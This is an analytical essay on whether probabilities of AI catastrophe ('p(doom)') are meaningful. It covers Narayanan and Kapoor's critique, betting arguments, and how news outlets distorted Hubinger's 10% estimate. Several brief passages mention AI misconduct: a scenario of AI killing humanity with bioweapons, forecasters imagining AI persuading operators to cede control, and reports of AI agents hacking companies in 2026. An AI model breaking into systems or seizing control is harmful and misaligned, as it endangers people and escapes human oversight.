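On 23 November, Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with the most lurid passage of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. He noted that 2027 was about six weeks away, but added that the authors had called 2027 only the most likely year and that their median dates were later.

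Critics have good reason to examine what influential people publish, even when a more cautious version would be easier to defend. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, and many people read it, so it was reasonable for Pinker to criticize it, though someone who steelmans might say he should have started with Alexander's simpler argument about successive models. If Pinker had answered only the best case for AI risk, readers of *AI 2027* might never have learned what he thought was wrong with the scenario.

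In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) observed that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. They disagree about what regulation should do. Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, while Pinker favours careful safety engineering and thinks talk of doom doesn't help. They could discuss that choice without converting each other, but each would need to describe the other's reasons in words the other would accept.

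## Is there any sound basis for putting a number on AI catastrophe?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Newspapers soon repeated the figure, in articles such as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

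Hinton's two remarks are compatible. Hubinger may be entitled to believe 10% even if his number gives the rest of us little evidence about the danger. And a number could be some evidence about the danger without being good enough to justify a law. People arguing about p(doom) are often addressing different questions, with one defending the right to hold an opinion and the other attacking policies based on it.

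### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known case against these numbers is mainly about policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in July 2024, and AI as Normal Technology republished it in October 2026 with a note saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government that limits people's freedom must give reasons that they could not reasonably reject.
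2. If the reason is a probability, it has to come from past cases, a reliable theory or someone's personal judgement.
3. There are no past cases similar enough to AI extinction.
4. There is no reliable theory of it either.
5. Without cases or a theory, personal judgement is guesswork, and nobody can check whose guesses are best.

They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of anyone's p(doom).

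Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that a government owes people an explanation when it makes them give something up, as it does when it stops companies from releasing AI models openly. Someone who gives you odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe you an explanation, because you can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would do if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would want to see the evidence first.

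Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Their estimates might differ by 20% depending on how they define "similar", which is close enough to set a premium. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, Tetlock noted that they could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

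Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons can be useful and that the difference between a Greek exit and human extinction from AI is one of degree, but they think the difference is very large. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as precedents for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

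Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula that can be applied to events that have never happened, shows how much the estimate depends on which cases we count. After *n* trials without the event, it gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next trial. If we count 98 major technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, the chance that the next one will is 1%, but if we count 9,998 inventions, it is 0.01%. The estimate changes a hundredfold without any new information about AI. Both calculations also treat AI as a typical invention, which people worried about catastrophe deny.

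Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids even though no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts and use the relationship between size and frequency to work out how often large ones should happen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. Both steps work because the same physical laws apply to large and small asteroids.

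For AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will develop and how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a human brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and it does not bear on whether people would lose control. Carlsmith's six steps are not a theory in this sense either, because he had to judge the probability of each one.

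Another difference, which a reader of the essay pointed out, is that scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. We can't do this with AI, because without people there would be no AI. It is also hard to imagine companies improving their systems without making them more controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. Christiano had the same difficulty when readers asked for his estimate in a world where nobody tried to prevent a takeover. Policymakers need such a baseline to judge how much a new law would help.

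But the asteroid estimate also involves personal judgement. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The possible mistake adds 1 in 10 million, ten times the calculated risk, and we can't calculate how likely the mistake is. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom on this problem and conclude that forecasts of AI extinction will always be guesses. By that standard, any estimate of a very small risk is partly a guess, but the estimates for AI are worse because they are almost entirely guesswork.

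Forecasts based on personal judgement can differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a chance too small to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor say these estimates differed by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

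Narayanan and Kapoor were even less impressed by the forecasters' explanations. Some forecasters imagined that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into giving up control. Others suggested that it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think the forecasters knew anything that made their guesses better than anyone else's.

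Track records can't show whose guesses are best, partly because standard scoring rules barely penalize mistakes about tiny risks. "AI as Normal Technology" illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability of an event, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1%. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure that F would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

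These enormous numbers depend on F and G answering different questions, so that luck hides the tiny difference in skill. In a tournament, both would answer the same questions. Their scores would then differ only on the 1% of questions where G rounds up, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than anyone can answer (the 2022 tournament had 172), so the practical point holds for human forecasters.

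Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Because the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes low estimates that prove wrong, they think an unsure forecaster will do best by choosing the upper end of her range. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Her best answer is the average, about 5%, which is 500 times the lower figure. But she should use the same 5% to price a bet or an insurance policy, so the scoring rule hasn't biased her. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that alarmed people are more likely to become forecasters or enter AI safety, which is a better reason to suspect that the estimates are too high.

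### What they don't object to

Narayanan and Kapoor think numerical forecasts are generally good. They don't mind academics forecasting AI extinction, and say the results may help companies and other private decision-makers. They don't accuse forecasters of deliberately misleading people or expect AI safety advocates to stop using probabilities. Their advice is for the people who receive the forecasts, especially policymakers.

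Narayanan and Kapoor would also like governments to use forecasts of nearer events, such as the effects of AI on jobs, as long as the questions are clear. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by exam results in maths, physics and computer science. They said that if they thought AI was 96% likely to match people in general by then, they would want governments to make managing the change a global priority.

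### "We simply do not know"

Economists were arguing about probabilities of this kind long before anyone worried about AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. He wanted to know why businesses still make profits under perfect competition (*Frank Hyneman Knight*, The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics). A factory owner can insure against fire because insurers know roughly how often factories burn down, so fire becomes an ordinary cost. But nobody can work out the chance that customers will lose interest in a new product, and Knight thought profit came from taking on this kind of uncertainty.

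Keynes (1937) argued in *The General Theory of Employment* that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, or the place of wealthy people in the society of 1970. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they could multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

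A European war began two and a half years later. Anyone deciding in 1937 whether to build a factory in Poland had to judge roughly how likely war was. They could not have got an estimate from Keynes's warning, but it should have made them distrust an adviser who claimed to have calculated the probability.

The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, updated this tradition in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that in many important decisions we can't even list the possible outcomes, so we should start by asking what is going on. One of their examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been hiding. His advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was there. Obama concluded that the odds were about 50-50 and that using numbers made it harder to see how little anyone knew.

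Harford gives an example that supports Kay and King. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. They hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have led the company to build the wrong machines. Someone with an accurate p(doom) could similarly prepare for a rogue superintelligence when the real danger was an engineered disease.

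Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay on the September estimates, applies Knight's distinction to AI and places existential threats firmly under uncertainty, because there are no cases to work from. It still lets people state a percentage, as long as everyone understands that the number describes the speaker's confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery. This compromise is sensible, but it needs an account of what a degree of confidence is and what rules it should follow.

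### What the betting argument proves

Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher, worked out such an account in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did so independently in the years that followed. Both treated a probability as a degree of belief and measured it by the bets a person would accept. If Nina's credence in some event is 5%, she should consider $5 a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

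Suppose Nina gives a 5% chance that an AI accident will kill at least 1,000 people by 2030, and a 10% chance that such an accident will happen because people lose control of an AI system. She has given the narrower event the higher probability, the same mistake found in the medians of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but people would survive this event to collect on a bet. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on the loss-of-control accident for $10 and buys a ticket from her on any AI accident of that size for $5.

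| What happens | Ticket she bought | Ticket she sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | −$10 | +$5 | **−$5** |
| An accident with some other cause | −$10 | −$95 | **−$105** |
| An accident through loss of control | +$90 | −$95 | **−$5** |

Nina loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. A person is vulnerable to one if and only if their credences break the rules of probability.

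People can also find such mistakes without a bookmaker, but only if they have stated numbers. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by Molly Hickman of Metaculus happens to contain one. She imagines a sceptic who gives extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance. He also sees a 1% chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and he would raise his credence in extinction to one in a thousand if that happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is 1 in 100,000, so his credence should already be at least ten times the number he gives. If he had only called extinction "extremely unlikely" and said the attack would make him "much more worried", nobody could have noticed the problem.

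The betting argument doesn't show that anyone's credences are accurate. Nina could satisfy it by lowering her 10% to 5%, by raising her 5% to 10%, or by giving both events 90%. Someone who is 90% sure a fair coin will land heads, and 10% sure it will land tails, is coherent. He would pay $90 for a ticket worth $50 on average, but no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from him on a single toss. Similarly, people with p(doom)s of 0.001% and 99% can both be coherent, although at least one of them is badly wrong.

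The argument doesn't require Nina to settle on one number. She might refuse to pay more than $1 for a ticket on an AI accident and refuse to sell one for less than $20. If she sets all her prices cautiously enough, nobody can guarantee that she loses money. De Finetti assumed that people would name one price for both buying and selling, but someone who agrees with Keynes has no reason to do so. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues more broadly that the theorems Yudkowsky cites in favour of Bayesian reasoning generally leave room for other kinds of reasoning to be correct.

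Ramsey and de Finetti answer the objection that a probability of extinction is meaningless. Hubinger can believe 10% as long as his other probabilities are consistent with it, but their argument gives no one else a reason to agree with him.

### Scott Alexander and Molly Hickman's replies

Alexander tries to go further in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten. He first argues for percentages over words, since "very unlikely" would describe both a trip to Pluto by 2050, which would take a great deal of luck, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy by then, which would break the known laws of physics.

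Alexander's strongest argument uses the example of Samotsvety, a team of very successful and well-calibrated forecasters. An oil trader who relied on their numbers would make more money in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached, and a critic insists that 17% still isn't a real probability, Alexander suggests calling it a "shmrobability" and using it in exactly the same way.

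This argument works well against someone who thinks that only repeatable events have probabilities. But Alexander then gives a shmrobability of 20% to AI destroying humanity before 2100, and says we should treat it like the others. We trust the 17% because people have checked many of the team's forecasts about similar events, and nobody has been able to do that for the 20%.

Critics also complain that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Alexander replies that a number is the result of someone's reasoning. He compares saying that Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, you learn that there are arguments you should read. That is fair, but the number is then only as good as the arguments. Climatologists have measurements and tested models, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation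 when they read the tournament forecasters' reasons.

Alexander accepts that credences about AI should be held more lightly than credences about impeachment or a Mars landing, but he thinks we still know something about the risk. He says that if we knew nothing, we should give AI a 50% chance of destroying the world, and that almost everyone finds this absurd because they know most technologies don't destroy the world. But he also thinks AI seems more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts.

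In *69 contra scott alexander on probability*, the hosts of a philosophy podcast objected strongly to the 50%. The figure certainly has a problem, because ignorance can't produce a number until someone has chosen the categories. If we divide the future into "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", ignorance seems to give each a half. If we divide it into destruction, utopia and something in between, destruction gets only a third. But Alexander can drop the 50% and keep his conclusion, because people who compare AI with a walnut cracker are using some knowledge, even if it doesn't take them as far as 20%.

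Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They object to these particular estimates because the evidence behind them is so poor, and they accept that this could change.

Hickman gives an example of forecasters doing well without an obvious reference class. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's forecast was 34% four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, newspapers carried claims that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, that an attack was "a distinct possibility", and that Russia would not invade.

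The changing number was more useful than the headlines, and one correct forecast is some evidence that forecasters can handle unusual events. But these forecasters had evidence to work from, with an army gathering on a border and a long history of wars in the region, and they were only weeks from learning the outcome. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither advantage, so Hickman's example better supports the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor already accept.

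*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a more modest case for the number, which doesn't depend on anyone's estimate being accurate. The writer asks employees of AI companies for their p(doom) to find out what to talk to them about. The writer explains the basic arguments to someone who answers below 1%, but discusses with someone at 80% what that person should do. The writer's own estimate is about 80%, and the writer admits to being badly calibrated. When p(doom) is used this way, the listener learns something about the speaker and can naturally go on to ask why they gave that number.

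### Uncertainty in both directions

The first reader to comment on the essay asked whether, if nobody can estimate the risk, it also follows that nobody can say it is negligible.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, shows how hard it is to avoid taking a view on the probability of AI catastrophe. In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), she compares a group of nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, with a larger study that gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The forecasts cover different events and periods, which explains some of the gap. Véliz says that predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless". But she also says that the lower ones are probably closer to the truth, which she would have no way of knowing if she were completely clueless.

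Narayanan and Kapoor have also found p(doom) useful for comparing opinions. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put the limit at around 0.015%, though they didn't offer that figure as an estimate of the risk.

More importantly, they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. They could answer that we often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. Locking the front door makes a burglary less likely, even if you have no idea how common burglaries are. But we can tell that locking the door helps because we know how burglars get into houses. If there is no reliable theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe, it is hard to see how anyone could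 be confident about which policies make one more likely.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* turns the same uncertainty into an argument for action. It argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, someone will develop a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. The argument depends on readers being unable to rule out the 1%, not on the figure being accurate, so it can still hold if a sceptic is right that this is another invented number.

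This kind of argument can easily prove too much, since we can't strictly rule out hostile aliens either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. People need some positive evidence to apply it to AI but not to aliens, and there is some. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, and the Los Angeles Times notes that about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. Nobody has comparable evidence about aliens, though this doesn't show that the probability of extinction from AI is 10%, or even 1%.

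### What a government may act on

Small differences between guesses can have huge consequences for policy. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Eighty million expected deaths could seem to justify almost any restriction on AI. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, and then even a 0.01% chance outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should pass a drastic law because of a calculation like this when the key input could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

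Their case is weaker if it means governments need a defensible probability before doing anything costly. Hickman cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who thought forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today was about as hard as predicting a modern US election from the results before 1804. Governments have no good estimate of that risk, yet they spend a great deal on reducing it, and they can defend the expense by explaining how a nuclear war might start and what it would do.

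It is also debatable who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor examine only why estimates might be too high, because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. They say the reasons estimates might be too low would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used low estimates to restrict people's freedom. But in the interview with The Irish Times, Véliz points out that the people making decisions about AI don't bear most of the risk. If a company's belief that its system is safe is as controversial as Hubinger's belief that it may not be, the public could ask why it should bear a risk based on the company's belief.

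Liberals have usually thought that governments need better reasons for banning something than for leaving it alone, and someone who agrees will side with Narayanan and Kapoor. But liberals also allow governments to stop people from endangering others, and nobody expects a chemical plant's neighbours to calculate the chance of an explosion before asking for an inspection. How strong a government's reasons must be also depends on what it wants to do. To halt AI development, it would need a strong case that the danger is real and that a halt would reduce it. To require outside safety tests, it could cite the OpenAI agents' break-in, which investigators can examine, without mentioning Hubinger's 10%.

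## What do social scientists and humanists say the numbers do in public debate?

Hubinger gave his estimate in a reply to Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He said that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, but he gave no probability. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. In the fullest version of the post, which appears in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

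### How the number changed in the news

Some outlets reported the forecast with an earlier date. The headline of Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon and gave a date about six years too early, although the summary beneath it was correct on both points. A columnist in The Irish Times also wrote 2030, credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", and asked why anyone would pay into a pension when humanity might not see the next World Cup.

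This probably happened because Coxon had written about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next decade, which runs to 2036. But if the risk is 10% over ten years and the same in every year, it is only about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if most of the danger comes later.

Other reports changed the number or its conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" from the 10% figure and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's post. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of extinction. "Non-zero" could mean one in a billion, and "acknowledged" presents Hubinger's opinion as fact. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee, which made a serving manager's statement look like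 a second resignation.

Hubinger also said that the risk from existing models was low. A BBC report, republished by Nairobi Law Monthly, included this, but CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* did not. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he made the remark after his first post, so some early reports may have been written before he said it.

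A few articles can't show how common such changes were. CBS News quoted the original sentence exactly, and Financial Express explained that the 10% was Hubinger's personal view, not Anthropic's.

### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared a post by Coxon with earlier warnings. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in its first two days.

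Lichtenberg thought the public had become more willing to listen, partly because many Americans had turned against data centres. By September, 64% of respondents in one poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, put more weight on what AI had recently done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. These explanations are hard to separate because the public was hearing about data centres and AI's recent actions at the same time.

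The number can't fully explain the reaction. Coxon's post didn't contain a number, and Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20% without causing anything like the same response.

Lichtenberg also discussed what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People hear a claim repeatedly, find it more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it to others. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right, and they don't show that 100 million people believed him.

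### Numbers as a substitute for trust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that experts rely on numbers most heavily when outsiders don't trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, had to defend its dams and flood-control projects against railways, power companies and rival agencies. It adopted increasingly strict rules for calculating costs and benefits, which let it attribute its choices to a method rather than favouritism. British actuaries in the nineteenth century had more standing, and when a parliamentary committee looked for fixed rules to judge whether insurance companies were sound, the actuaries insisted that this took the judgement of experienced men.

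Hubinger was asking for the kind of trust the actuaries wanted, although his percentage looks like something the Corps would have produced. He published no calculation for anyone to repeat, so readers had to judge him and his employer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people widely saw his post as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing.

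Jake Gold, a software engineer, made the strongest complaint about this mismatch in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argued that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company will assume that the number is an expert's estimate and that it is based on data. He thought both assumptions were wrong, and that Hubinger should have explained the danger without a number.

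Gold is right that the figure came from personal judgement, but he offered no evidence about what readers assumed. The experiments with officials at the National War College don't settle what readers assumed, because those officials read a warning that the estimates were subjective. Hubinger's "I personally think" is a shorter warning of the same kind, and anyone who saw only a headline would probably have missed it.

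Gold also pointed out that Hubinger left college in 2019, although experience doesn't help much with such estimates. Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and gives a similar figure, but Scribner quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

### What a percentage leaves out

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the word "commensuration" for turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), they argue that this makes things easier to compare by discarding much of what distinguishes them. It can also offend people who think some things should not be compared. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the land of a Yavapai community. The Yavapai refused to treat the land as replaceable with money.

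A probability lets people compare human extinction with any other uncertain event. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* described Hubinger's figure as slightly less than the odds of the New York Jets reaching the 2026 playoffs. The joke works because the probabilities are close even though the events are very different.

The comparison also leaves out responsibility. Football fans can do nothing about the Jets' odds, but people at Anthropic and elsewhere decide every day whether to keep building more powerful AI. Axios made a better comparison when it asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. Passengers would ask why Boeing was still building the aircraft, not how well calibrated the estimate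 was.

Axios suggested that people inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside take it as a safety warning. The two interpretations are compatible. If Hubinger means 10% as a credence, he thinks extinction is as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of ten, however little evidence he has. People who mean only that they have no idea should therefore say so instead of giving a number.

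Numbers can also become labels for people. Espeland and Stevens distinguished numbers that measure something from numbers that only identify it, like those on players' shirts. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, mocked AI researchers for introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "an over 10% guy". The site attributed this habit to the culture of venture capital, in which investors back ten implausible companies because one might succeed.

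Espeland and Stevens don't think commensuration is always harmful, and it can draw attention to something people have ignored. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on the existential threat from AI months earlier, so Hubinger's number can't have caused all the political interest.

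### Advice that hides doubt

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argued in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that governments press experts for a single definitive answer, and that experts respond by understating their disagreements and the gaps in their knowledge. He wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice instead, setting out several reasonable answers and explaining which assumptions lead to each.

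News reports about p(doom) often include several people's estimates. Scribner listed figures from Elon Musk's 20% to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, along with AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than nuclear war. But readers can't tell from such a list why these people disagree. A conditional estimate, which states what it assumes, would be more useful. Christiano came closer to this in 2023, when he gave one figure that allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover and another that didn't.

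Maxwell's phrase "without proper safeguards" turned Hubinger's figure into a conditional estimate of this kind. The condition would have been helpful if Hubinger had stated it, but he had said only that nobody yet had a plan for superintelligence. Readers might have concluded from Maxwell's phrase that Hubinger thought the danger would be much smaller with safeguards.

Stirling's explanation of why experts hide doubt does not fit this case very well. No official had demanded a number from Hubinger, and he volunteered that his own company had no solution. His view was compressed because the post was short and the headlines were even shorter.

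*Five Ways to Ensure That Models Serve Society* (2020), by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, turns these criticisms into practical rules. Porter, Espeland and Stirling are co-authors, as is John Kay, whose doubts about numbers came up in connection with the bin Laden raid. They wrote it early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments were relying on models of the disease's spread. They ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid more complexity or precision than the evidence supports, and say whose interests shaped the work. They also ask modellers to consider the effects that publishing a number may have, and to admit what they don't know, even if that means telling a minister that no number can answer the question.

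Readers can't apply the first rule to Hubinger's 10%, because he published no model whose assumptions anyone could test. With Carlsmith's six steps, they can change the probability of one step and see how the total changes.

Saltelli and colleagues also warn that when a simple story centres on a number, people may stop noticing other estimates. Hubinger gave more than a 10% chance of everyone dying by 2036. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 2% chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure is at least five times as high, for a much worse event with a much earlier deadline. That doesn't make it wrong, but newspaper readers deserved to know it was unusual.

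Another way to examine a probability of doom is to ask how the disaster would happen. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental dangers from exaggerated ones, discusses a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but thought AI might secretly manufacture enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't make more warheads. It's a good question, and they could ask it only because RAND had described a mechanism, which Hubinger's post didn't do.

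### Prediction as power

Carissa Véliz treats predictions as attempts to influence people as well as to describe the future. In *Prophecy* (2026) she tells a story, which Harford repeats, about an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France. The astrologer correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. Alarmed, the king decided to have him killed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer said that he would die three days before the king. Whether or not this prediction was true, it protected him by giving Louis a reason to keep him alive.

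Véliz told The Irish Times that fear can paralyse people or make them willing to give power to those who promise safety. She advised the public to be wary of technology companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk". In a later post she wrote that the future is produced rather than predicted.

Coxon's account of Anthropic supports part of this. He said that people there understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build superintelligence first. If he is right, their forecast about what rivals will do is helping to cause the race it describes. But Hubinger's 10% is a different forecast, and it would more naturally discourage racing.

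There is less evidence that fear made the public want to give AI companies more power. The most visible proposals after the two posts would weaken the companies. Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Fear could still help the companies later, for instance if lawmakers wrote rules that only the largest could afford to follow, but that is also a guess about the future.

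Harford is interested in the many other reasons people make predictions, such as to make small talk, get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success applying Isaac Newton's ideas to the economy, but did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford asks whether "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about regulation, jobs, misinformation and extinction, or a good way to avoid them.

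In September, Hubinger's post led some people to ask which systems were dangerous. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doesn't think language models can become superintelligent, used the post to explain that the summer's hacks involved agents with hacking tools, few safeguards and long periods without supervision. He argued that companies should stop making that kind of agent more powerful. Other people, according to Interconnects, went through Coxon's account data and personal life, which didn't help anyone understand AI.

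### The culture behind the estimates

Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton began studying AI safety in spring 2022 to describe its "epistemic culture", the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term for the ways a community produces knowledge and passes it on. They read the founding texts on existential risk, and Ahmed attended a talk by a researcher then working at Anthropic. The team also identified the research, fellowships and organisations that funders supported, then analysed what the funding had produced.

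*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies a closely connected group of communities and four main ways in which its ideas developed and spread: online community-building, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Some competitions offered up to $1 million in prizes. A student might read a book about superintelligence, join a web forum to discuss it, and find a job through a careers service run by people with similar beliefs. Ahmed noted that more and more newcomers had no connection with effective altruism but still had to pass through institutions that its ideas had shaped.

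This helps to explain why Hubinger could mention a 10% chance of extinction so casually, since saying so was ordinary among his colleagues.

Ahmed worried that the field could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other points of view. Her evidence that the communities share funders, forums and career paths is a good reason to look for shared mistakes, but it can't show that their beliefs are false or how much the forecasts in particular changed anyone's mind. She wrote that some people in the field treat a model that beats forecasters' expectations as a reason to spend more on safety. That would be a bias if they never drew the opposite conclusion from slow progress, but the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later when progress was slower than it expected.

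Her description is also out of date in one respect. In 2023 she wrote that this kind of safety work was concerned with a future hundreds of years away, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They argue that the ideals behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence come from twentieth-century eugenics, and that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. They also say that developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can write safety procedures for such systems.

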